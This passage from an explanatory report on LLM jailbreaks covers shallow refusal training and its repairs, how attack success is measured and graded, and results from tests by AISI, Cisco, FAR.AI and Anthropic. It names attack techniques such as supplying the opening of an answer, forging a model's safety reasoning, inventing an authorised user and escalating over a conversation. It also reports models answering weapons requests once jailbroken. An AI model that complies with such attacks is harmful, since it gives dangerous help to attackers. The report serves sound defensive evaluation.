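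The assumption that the bad component stays bad is easier to break. Suppose training gave a model a one-half chance of stopping at each sentence of a harmful text. A run of $n$ harmful sentences would be $2^n$ times less likely, and no component that stays bad indefinitely could keep a fixed share of the mixture. The theorem wouldn't apply to such a model, which is what training models to refuse at any point in a response tries to produce.

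Real models may also differ from the theorem, in which a sentence has the same effect whether the user or the model wrote it. A developer can train a model to discount compliant-looking text in a user's message, and a model that did this perfectly would be much harder to jailbreak. The success of long prompts full of compliant examples suggests that models have not learned to do this reliably.

The score also applies only to the next sentence, while useful help with a weapon takes many sentences that are all correct. And the theorem covers a model on its own, with no classifier reading the prompt and no limit on the prompt's length. Wolf and colleagues note that a length limit could in theory act as a guardrail. So even if every assumption held, the result would apply to trained refusals, not to a whole product.

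### The precedent of image classifiers

Researchers in image recognition met a similar problem a decade earlier. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to see could make a classifier mislabel a picture. Pictures altered this way became known as adversarial examples.

The most successful repair was adversarial training, in the form Madry and colleagues proposed in 2017. It searches for the small change to a picture that most misleads the current classifier, adjusts the classifier to label the altered picture correctly, and repeats. On a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, their classifier correctly labeled about 87% of ordinary pictures and about 46% of altered ones. By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues had raised accuracy on altered pictures to about 74%, using far more data and computing power.

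Many other repairs seemed to work until someone attacked them properly. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. They defeated six completely and one partly by designing their attacks around how each defence worked.

Language models may be harder to protect than image classifiers. The classifiers failed even when researchers strictly limited how much an attacker could change each pixel, whereas a jailbreaker can write anything. But developers care most about refusals in a few dangerous domains rather than every possible input. Attacks on text are also harder to find automatically, because a word can't change by a tiny amount. The image-classifier precedent is a good reason to distrust a new defence that only its inventors have attacked, but it doesn't prove that robust refusals are impossible.

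### What the repairs have achieved

**Deeper refusal training.** Qi and colleagues wrote the missing examples, 256 answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, and fine-tuned the Llama chat model on them. The harmful opening was between 1 and 100 tokens long in half of the training and absent in the other half. They also trained the model on ordinary requests paired with its original answers, which kept the rest of its behaviour steady.

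| Attack on the Llama chat model | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplied opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Machine-searched text, first test set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Machine-searched text, second test set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied random sampling, first test set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied random sampling, second test set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

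The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The safety gain was large for such a small change in training, which is strong evidence against the idea that the weakness can't be reduced. But attack text found by automated search still worked almost a fifth of the time, and retraining on harmful data could still undo the refusals.

Later work has deepened refusals in other ways. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models in stages and reports about three times as much suppression of unsafe text as a standard method, across three models. The effect lasts well into the answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. The models also better resisted attacks that supply the opening of the answer.

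Lyu and colleagues adapt adversarial training, the image researchers' procedure, to their inserted passages. For each refusal, they look for the insertion most likely to keep the current model on a harmful path, in practice by picking the worst of several random ones. They then train the model to return to refusing. The trained models resisted insertions better and remained competitive against supplied openings and several common jailbreaks, but they present this as a first implementation.

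Earlier versions of adversarial training did badly when people attacked them by hand. In 2024, Li and colleagues at Scale AI had human testers hold conversations with models trained with four such defences, one of which taught a model to break off and refuse at any point in an answer. The testers succeeded on more than 70% of harmful requests, while automated single-message attacks had succeeded less than 10% of the time.

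In December 2024 OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers. A model first produces reasoning and answers with the rules in its prompt. The developer then removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the same reasoning and answers, so that it has to learn the rules. In a later stage of reinforcement learning, a grader with access to the rules scores the answers.

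OpenAI used this method on its open-weight gpt-oss models, which lets outsiders test it. In the study of 50 models, gpt-oss-120b was unusually resistant to openings supplied at the start of its reasoning, which together succeeded on only 25% of requests. When the attackers made the model skip its reasoning, they succeeded on at least 99%. Forging the beginning of the model's safety assessment, so that it appeared to have already cleared the request, succeeded alone on 92.2%. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces the unsafe behaviour that survives this kind of training to the base model.

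*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a related design, in which the model assesses the request and commits to a decision before replying. Its divergence from the untrained model is spread across the assessment rather than concentrated in the first few tokens. When the researchers overwrote the decision, though, the reply became more or less safe to match. Training had also made the reply itself somewhat safer, so the decision wasn't the only protection. But if a model relies on its reasoning for safety, that reasoning is an obvious target for an attacker who can forge it.

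Repairs commonly stop the attacks their designers had in mind but fail against attacks designed for the repair. In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted attacks to each of 12 recent defences, some of them trained models and others filters. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. This could be because training makes attacks harder without removing the weakness, or because a young field tests its defences poorly, and the evidence so far doesn't show which explanation is right. Present methods are clearly part of the problem, since a few hundred examples can fix so much of it, but nobody has yet shown that better methods would fix the rest.

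A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, so that a jailbreak exposes less. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. Even after the cuts, anyone who got past the new model's refusals would therefore have a far more capable hacking tool than the old model.

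## How to tell whether a jailbreak succeeded

A report that someone jailbroke a model may mean that the model gave one bad answer in a hundred tries, or that a single technique gets it to answer almost any question about nerve agents. Researchers can distinguish these cases with several measures, and the same experiment can look alarming or trivial depending on which one they report.

### What each measure counts

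Suppose testers send a model 50 harmful requests, 100 times each, and 100 of the 5,000 answers are harmful. The attack success rate per attempt is 2%. The rate per request is the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer. It would be 100% if every request succeeded twice, but only 2% if one request succeeded every time and the others never did. For $n$ requests with up to $K$ answers each, the rate per request is

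$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[J(q_i,y_{it})=1\ \text{for some}\ t\le K\big],$$

where $y_{it}$ is the $t$-th answer to request $q_i$ and the grader $J$ returns 1 for a success.

Papers on jailbreaks mostly report the success rate per request, which means little unless the reader knows $K$, the number of answers sampled for each request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a paper that compared a new attack's 89% success rate with 31% for an older attack that used text found by automated search. The new attack took the best of 392 answers to each request, while the older one got a single answer. If each answer had a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful 98% of the time.

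Chouldechova and colleagues also checked a large comparison that had tested 17 jailbreaks with about 50 tries per request. They sent the same requests to one of the models tested, Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with no jailbreak and with the randomness turned up. This succeeded on 83% of the requests. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak had scored 88% on that model, and most had scored below 60%. The graders weren't identical, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent success may have come from repeated tries.

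**Universality** means that one technique works across a whole domain, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each step of a project. Testers set different thresholds for this, and FAR.AI uses 75%. A model can be vulnerable on nearly every request even if no single jailbreak is universal. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried 37 jailbreaks on OpenAI's GPT-4o and scored the usefulness of the answers from 0 to 1. The best single jailbreak averaged 0.74, but choosing the best one for each request raised the average to 0.95. A real attacker would have to recognise the best answer, which is hard without the expertise they are trying to get from the model.

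**Answer quality** is how much a response helps with the original request. A success rate does not reflect this if the grader counts vague and detailed answers equally.

**Effort** is the time or money needed to find an attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. This time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The roughly 40-fold increase applies only to certain categories of malicious request, according to the Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Xander Davies explained in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that companies have concentrated on a subset of misuse, so a model can resist experts for hours in those areas and still produce toxic text for anyone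 who words a request cleverly.

The time testers need to find a jailbreak is closer to what a defender wants to know than the percentage of attempts that succeed, but it depends on the testers' skill and prior knowledge of the product. It also measures only the effort of discovery. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, others can use it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it.

### What repetition adds

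If each attempt has a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts works is about 87%, since $1-0.98^{100}\approx 0.87$. Real attempts are often not independent. If the developer sets a model to pick the most likely next word every time, repeating a refused prompt will usually produce the same refusal. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts.

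The 2% may also be an average over very different requests. Suppose half of the requests have a 4% chance of success per attempt and the other half have no chance. After 100 attempts at each request, the attacker has probably succeeded on 98% of the first half and none of the second. That is 49% of all requests, compared with 87% if every request had a 2% chance per attempt.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data from repeated attacks on models including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. For each of 159 requests, the chance of success rose as the formula predicts. The average over all requests rose much more slowly, because some requests had tiny chances and held it down. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the average after $k$ attempts with a power law,

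$$-\log(\text{average success rate}) \approx a k^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the law is this clean, so it is risky to extrapolate from a few hundred attempts to many thousands.

Account bans also cut attempts short. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds and $q$ the chance that a failed attempt gets the account closed. The chance of succeeding before a ban is then

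$$\frac{p}{p+q-pq}.$$

With $p=2\%$ and $q=5\%$, this is 29%, even if the attacker never gives up. With four accounts it rises to about 75%, so bans work best where new accounts are hard to get.

Most published data on repeated jailbreak attempts come from tests without account bans. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, left commercial models out of their experiments partly because submitting harmful queries often got accounts suspended. This is some evidence that bans interrupt bulk attacks, but it also means outsiders know less about how well commercial products resist such attacks.

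### Who decides that an answer is harmful

Reading thousands of answers for every experiment is impractical, so researchers use automatic graders. The simplest ones search for refusal phrases like "I cannot" and count any answer without one as a success.

One paper reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time, and it printed the beginning of what looked like bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the full answers were mostly empty or incoherent and contained nothing usable about explosives.

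They built StrongREJECT, a set of 313 forbidden requests with a grader that measures usefulness. A language model decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

To test the StrongREJECT grader, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers from four models, produced with 17 jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the search for refusal phrases overrated the answers by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT overrated them by 0.01. The phrase search also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the opposite order from the human raters. Souly and colleagues also found that the jailbreaks best at overcoming refusals tended to make answers worse, an effect now called the jailbreak tax.

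StrongREJECT can't establish that an answer is dangerous, because a wrong recipe can be specific and convincing. A person with internet access could also write a good answer to each request within an hour. This makes grading easier and publication safer, but it means that a high score isn't evidence of a capability gain.

Crude grading still makes translation attacks look more successful than they are. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports that they succeeded 96.0% of the time when graded by a search for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when graded by a model applying StrongREJECT's criteria. On one model, 31 of the 50 answers that the researchers reviewed only translated the request back into English.

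Better graders agree with people most of the time. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) compared six graders on two sets of answers that people had already labelled. The first set had 400 answers, including refusals, from four older models. The second had 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, with no outright refusals, and people had labelled 73 of these answers as successful jailbreaks. Five of the graders need a language model to run, and Mu used the same model for all five.

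The best grader, JADES, splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, and counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the failures as successes. StrongREJECT agreed on 89.5% and 93.0%. JailbreakBench's grader, which gives a single overall verdict, agreed on 85.5% of the second set, but the human labels matched only 64.7% of the successes it reported. JADES's developers created the first set, which might have favoured their grader, but it also did best on the second.

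Even these error rates are large when real successes are rare. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the grader catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts. Take a model with a true rate of 1%, and a grader that catches 95% of successes and wrongly counts 4% of failures. The measured rate is 4.9%, and about four in five of the reported successes are errors.

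Grading errors matter more when an attack is repeated. If a grader mistakes 1% of failed attempts for successes, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of marking at least one of 100 failed attempts as a success.

Schwinn and colleagues collected human labels for 6,642 answers that a version of StrongREJECT had counted as successes, and people rated only 1,437 of them (22%) as harmful. On a balanced sample of these answers, four other graders did little better than chance. The researchers deliberately chose hard cases by excluding every answer the first grader had marked as safe, which probably explains much of the difference from Mu's results. But hard cases can determine the reported success rate of an attack that makes thousands of attempts and succeeds if the grader accepts any one of them. In one comparison, such an attack had the highest success rate before Schwinn and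 colleagues corrected for false successes and the lowest afterwards.

Graders can also make a model look safer than it is. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four graders on 596 labelled answers. A classifier trained for this task caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, while three small chat models caught between 6% and 65%.

No grader can correct for badly chosen requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests and found one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of the ten requests about politics. Answering such requests is not evidence that a model's safeguards failed.

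### What a failure to find a jailbreak proves

Suppose testers draw 1,000 attacks at random from a large pool and none succeeds. If the true success rate in the pool is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%. When none of $n$ trials succeeds, a shortcut for this upper limit is $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the shortcut to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*.

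The 0.3% bound is weaker than it sounds, because at that rate someone who made another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every success. One of Gao's chat models caught only 17% of harmful answers, and with that grader the bound would be about 1.7%. If the 1,000 attacks are rewordings of 20 techniques, and all versions of a technique succeed or fail together, the effective sample size is 20 and the bound is 14%.

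Most importantly, the bound applies only to attacks in the pool. Tests often use a fixed list of published jailbreaks, which developers are most likely to have trained against. A low success rate may only show that the developer has seen the list, since small changes in wording can make a blocked prompt work again, as they did with ChatGPT in 2023.

The proper test of a defence is an attacker who knows how it works and changes tactics to beat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) automated this with a program that proposes attacks, scores how close each one came to working, and uses the most promising to write the next batch. One defence against prompt injection had let through 2% of attacks on a standard fixed test, but the adapted attacks succeeded 96% of the time. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out any that had only fooled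 the grader.

They also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. On a selection of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person succeeded on every task. The human attackers probably did better partly because there were so many of them.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They allowed attacks to use a lot of computation, and against some filters their program had access to the filter's confidence score, which ordinary users can't see. A defence that fails this test might still stop casual attackers, so the result is more useful alongside an estimate of the effort needed. Passing doesn't prove that a defence is safe, but it is stronger evidence of safety when the attackers had more skill, time and information.

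### Checking a headline success rate

- **Which product?** Find out whether the testers attacked the bare model or the whole product, with its classifiers, monitoring and bans switched on.
- **Which requests?** Check that a full answer would help someone do harm, and that the model normally refuses when asked plainly.
- **How many tries?** Look for the number of answers per request, and whether one success was enough. For a claim of safety, ask whether the attackers could adapt.
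- **Who graded?** An automatic grader needs a check against human labels, on answers from the same kind of attack and model.
- **Compared with what?** The fairest baseline for a jailbreak is the same set of requests without it, sent the same number of times and scored by the same grader.

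## What tests of deployed models have found

The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), now the AI Security Institute, published its first technical results in May 2024. AISI tested four unnamed language models from major developers, all in public use. Its testers used HarmBench, a public list of harmful requests, and a private set of questions seeking information with little innocent use. They asked each question first without a jailbreak and then with one.

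The jailbreaks were simple. Some placed the question in a fixed template, and others rewrote it in a few automated steps. The testers tuned one attack for each model on a small group of questions and tested it on others they had held back, so the results didn't depend on tailoring an attack to a particular question.

Most of the models rarely complied when asked plainly, although one answered up to 28% of the private questions. With a jailbreak and five tries per question, every model answered "almost every question" at least once. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reported a range of 90 to 100%. Allowing five tries inflates these figures, since one success was enough for a question to count as answered.

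AISI also checked whether the jailbreaks made answers worse. It had no answer key it could use to report accuracy on the harmful questions, so it asked harmless questions on similar subjects with and without the jailbreak. The jailbreak didn't substantially reduce the share of correct answers. This is indirect evidence that the models' harmful answers were often correct too.

### From minutes to hours

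When the AI Security Institute published its Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, it had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. To count, a jailbreak had to extract forbidden information reliably, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The report's main evidence of progress is a comparison of two models, released six months apart, that were both attacked with requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier model, using a publicly known weakness. Jailbreaking the later model took more than seven hours and required a new technique. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer.

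That comparison covers only two models and a small group of experts, and Xander Davies, who presented the results in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, called attack time "a pretty rough metric". The results also depend heavily on which harms and models are compared. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. According to the talk's written summary, open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

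The Institute also found that a model's general capability was a poor guide to how well it resisted attack. Davies had met people who expected the problem to fade as models became clever enough to recognise manipulation. The Institute checked this with data from a public contest, run with the security company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked AI agents. It compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models tended to resist slightly better, but differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$, a correlation of about 0.31).

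The contest can't isolate the effect of capability, because the models came from different companies, which had spent different amounts on safeguards. The Institute thinks this spending matters most. It also says that capability can help the attacker, because a capable model may understand a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't read.

### Simple attacks and long conversations in 2026

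Simple attacks still worked on some new models in 2026. Struppek and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May through DeepSeek's own API. Each of three attacks succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every domain they tested, including biological weapons and cyberattacks.

The jailbreak already published for the model's predecessor was the quickest and took an attacker about 15 minutes. Inventing a user with special authorisation took about 45 minutes, and supplying the opening of the model's answer took about 150 minutes. The jailbroken model was nearly as useful as before for biology, chemistry and coding tasks. DeepSeek could add checks to its own service, but it can't patch copies that other people have downloaded.

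In *Proprietary Problems*, published later that month, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models for the networking company Cisco. They sent each model 2,006 single-message attacks. They also ran a total of 1,456 conversations with the models, in which the attacker could rephrase a refused request, adopt a persona or escalate gradually. The table gives the attack success rates for some of the models.

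| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 looked almost equally safe when attackers could send only one message, but conversational attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4. Turning on reasoning roughly halved the success rate of conversational attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast, so two businesses using that model could have very different protection depending on whether they turn reasoning on.

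All three of Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks spread over a conversation much better than attacks in a single message, even though a conversation should give an attacker at least as many chances. The most likely reason is that Cisco's two sets of attacks weren't equally difficult. If so, the gap between the columns doesn't measure only the effect of conversation. Cisco also ran only about 97 conversations per model, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

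Cisco tested models without the filters and system prompts of a finished product, and it chose prompts for their difficulty. It also counted many kinds of harm. Single-message attacks succeeded most often at producing hate speech, profanity and specialised advice.

In July 2026, The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* gave attack success rates of 8 to 88% across 15 models, a range that has been widely repeated. It matches Cisco's May results for all kinds of harm on models from the same five developers, so it almost certainly isn't a success rate for bioweapon questions. The article also relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco's researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. That finding is more serious, but it doesn't show how often the method works or how useful the information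 was.

### The same 1,500 attacks on every model

Most of these tests are hard to compare because the attacks, requests and graders differed. FAR.AI, the non-profit that tested DeepSeek, tried to fix this in July 2026 by running one set of attacks against leading models from four developers. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, began with 67 techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 techniques, such as a fictional document with a gap for the model to fill, could carry a harmful request by themselves. The rest added elements such as a persona, an encoding or a scripted follow-up message.

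The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The researchers also assembled 360 harmful requests, divided equally between chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half the requests were openly malicious, and the rest were technical questions that outside experts had reviewed to make sure the information was dangerous whatever reason a user gave.

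Timm and colleagues tested in stages because running every combination on every request would have cost too much. A combination first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of another 24. They tested the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in that domain, and called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert choices | Average cost of finding one at random |
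|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,200 |

More than three-quarters of the combinations the expert chose were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random combinations. But expert and random attacks did best in nearly the same domains, so the expert mostly found stronger attacks on the same weak points.

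The researchers also tested three older models and found no universal jailbreaks for two of them, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April after targeted red-teaming of its cybersecurity and biology capabilities, according to the company's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The third model, Grok 4.3, had ten universal jailbreaks for biology among the expert's choices. Grok 4.5 had none, but it did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

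The automated graders counted an answer as a success only if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. In a check of 600 answers against human labels, they wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of successes.

Because the graders missed about 24% of successes, a technique that worked every time would score about 76%, barely above the 75% threshold for counting as universal. In biology they missed a third, so the same technique would score about 67% and fall short. The error rate may be lower for the most effective jailbreaks, and ten did reach the threshold on Grok 4.3. Even so, the random search's failure to find a universal biology jailbreak on any of the four models is weaker evidence than it looks.

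Successes missed by the graders probably don't affect the results for Anthropic and OpenAI. People also labelled 200 randomly chosen attempts on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review they found no real successes.

### How FAR.AI calculated the prices

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the amount spent on the random search divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found, so the whole search must have cost about $3,700.

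A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and would stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate for each domain. They imagine an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests, drops it unless at least half succeed, and otherwise continues to 103 requests to confirm that it is universal. The expected cost is

$$c\,\big[8+95s\big]\times\frac{N}{W}\times R.$$

$c$ is the average price of one attempt and $s$ is the average chance that a combination passes the first check, so the bracket is the expected number of attempts per combination. $N$ is the number of combinations in the pool and $W$ is the number expected to pass both checks, so the attacker must try $N/W$ combinations. $R$ raises the price when the successful combinations are near-copies of each other, because a cluster of similar jailbreaks is harder to find than the same number scattered through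 the pool.

By this method, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206 in the four domains where the search found one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the range is $307 to $581.

The prices depend heavily on the estimation method. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes cyberattacks as Grok 4.5's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak, a figure that appears to be the simple average. Under the second estimate, cyberattacks are instead the most expensive of Grok's four vulnerable domains. The order of the models is much more stable, with Grok 4.5 remaining the cheapest to jailbreak and Gemini 3.1 Pro the next cheapest when the researchers varied their assumptions.

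When the search finds nothing, $W$ is zero and the formula gives an infinite price. The researchers instead set $W$ to about 3, using the same reasoning as the surgeons' rule of three, which gives $14,200 as a statistical lower limit on the cost of random search. This figure is the same for every domain on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it seems to reflect how long FAR.AI searched more than how strong each product is. It can't show which of the two better models is harder to break.

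FAR.AI's headline claim of a more than hundredfold difference in cost comes from comparing this lower limit with the simple averages. With the second method used for both, the limit is 69 to 139 times the price for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and 24 to 46 times the price for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These gaps are still large, and the true gaps could be much larger.

All these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They include the developer's charges for using the model but not the work of building the toolkit or the risk of account bans.

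### What the leaderboard leaves out

FAR.AI excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which are often the most effective against strong safeguards. It also didn't test models acting as agents or check whether the harmful answers were correct. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, said the test was deliberately not the hardest possible, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*.

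Even within the pool of fixed attacks, many could still work if 1,000 random tries all fail. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of combinations that work is about 0.3%, or 300,000 out of 100 million.

The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore compatible with the UK institute's record of jailbreaking every system it tested, since its experts spend hours inventing attacks for a particular product. According to a summary of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card by Penligent, a security vendor, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks. If so, its experts succeeded where 1,500 fixed combinations had failed.

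FAR.AI's results are good evidence that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist recycled public jailbreak techniques much better than Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do. They are much weaker evidence of how well the models would resist a determined expert. The results for the two less resistant models are easier to interpret, because an attacker who can adapt could only do better.

### Differences between developers, subjects and models

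The gaps between developers matter because an attacker who is refused by one model can try another, so strong safeguards on Claude don't protect anyone from misuse of Grok.

Open-weight models have also been jailbroken. Vallance (2026), in *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*, reported for the BBC that the security company Mindgard had jailbroken two of Moonshot's Kimi models, K2.6 and K3 Swarm, in July. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that once jailbroken, the model would "talk about any topic" and suggest other nefarious ideas unprompted. Moonshot began an internal review, but its later Kimi K3.1 Pro also complied with nearly all harmful requests when FAR.AI wrote the opening of the model's answers.

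Biology usually has the strongest protection. FAR.AI measured this by sending its harmful requests without any jailbreak and counting how many the developer's service blocked before the model answered. These are the results for the technical requests.

| Subject of request | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 80.6% | 97.2% | 80.6% | 100% |
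| Chemical | 38.9% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2.8% | 0% | 19.9% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 100% |

All four services blocked most of the biological requests, but only Anthropic's and OpenAI's blocked most of the cyber requests. A service that blocks few plain requests can still resist jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked few chemical requests in advance, but none of the 1,500 combinations was a universal chemical jailbreak for it. Some of that resistance must come from trained refusals or from checks on disguised requests and on answers.

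Timm and colleagues say developers have put most effort into safeguards against biological weapons and cyberattacks. The UK institute suggests that protection also differs between domains because subjects with few innocent uses are easier to block without frustrating legitimate users. This explanation fits cyberattacks especially well, because defenders need much of the same help as attackers. But not every model has strong protection for biology. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did about as badly there as in every other domain.

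Cisco's tests also found that a developer's more capable models were not always more resistant to jailbreaks. Conversational attacks succeeded 24.7% of the time on GPT-5.4, 12.2% on the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, and 12.6% on the still smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. They succeeded 16.2% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.2% on its predecessor, Opus 4.5, though a gap that small may be due to chance.

An earlier Cisco test of eight open-weight models had a similar result. Conversational attacks succeeded in 92.8% of attempts against Mistral Large-2 but only 25.9% against Gemma-3-1B, by far the smallest model in the group, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*. The attacks may have failed more often against Gemma partly because it couldn't follow the more complicated ones.

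The ranking of developers can also change quickly. *AI Insights August 2026* (2026), from the security company F5, reports that Claude Fable 5 entered F5's own leaderboard at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, much as in FAR.AI's test. In F5's later *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 was third and Claude Fable 5.1 seventh. F5 doesn't use FAR.AI's attacks, so this doesn't show that Grok 4.7 would resist them. But only a new test could show whether FAR.AI's prices for Grok 4.5 hold for Grok 4.7.

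## Trained refusals compared with added filters and monitoring

A product may resist jailbreaks better because of its model's trained refusals or because of its filters, and most rankings can't separate the two. Training clearly accounts for some of the difference, since Cisco found large gaps between models even when they were tested without a finished product's filters. But in the most direct comparison of the two safeguards, which Anthropic published in January 2025, filters stopped far more attacks than training did.

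Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, took a random sample of prompts that people had written to attack a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They measured how often these prompts worked with different safeguards in place.

| Safeguards | Prompts that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
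| Safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and a filter on requests | 2% |
| Safety training and filters on requests and answers | 0.5% |

Even the model with no safeguards gave few harmful answers, probably because many attackers had reworded their questions until they no longer asked for anything dangerous. The comparison covers one model from 2024 and one group of subjects, and developers have improved refusals since then, so it doesn't show how much of the progress up to 2026 came from filters.

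### How a classifier learns from written rules

Anthropic's filters are classifiers, which it trains in five steps:

1. People write a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the classifier should block and what it should allow. The rules for chemical weapons block help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals, but allow high-school chemistry.
2. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
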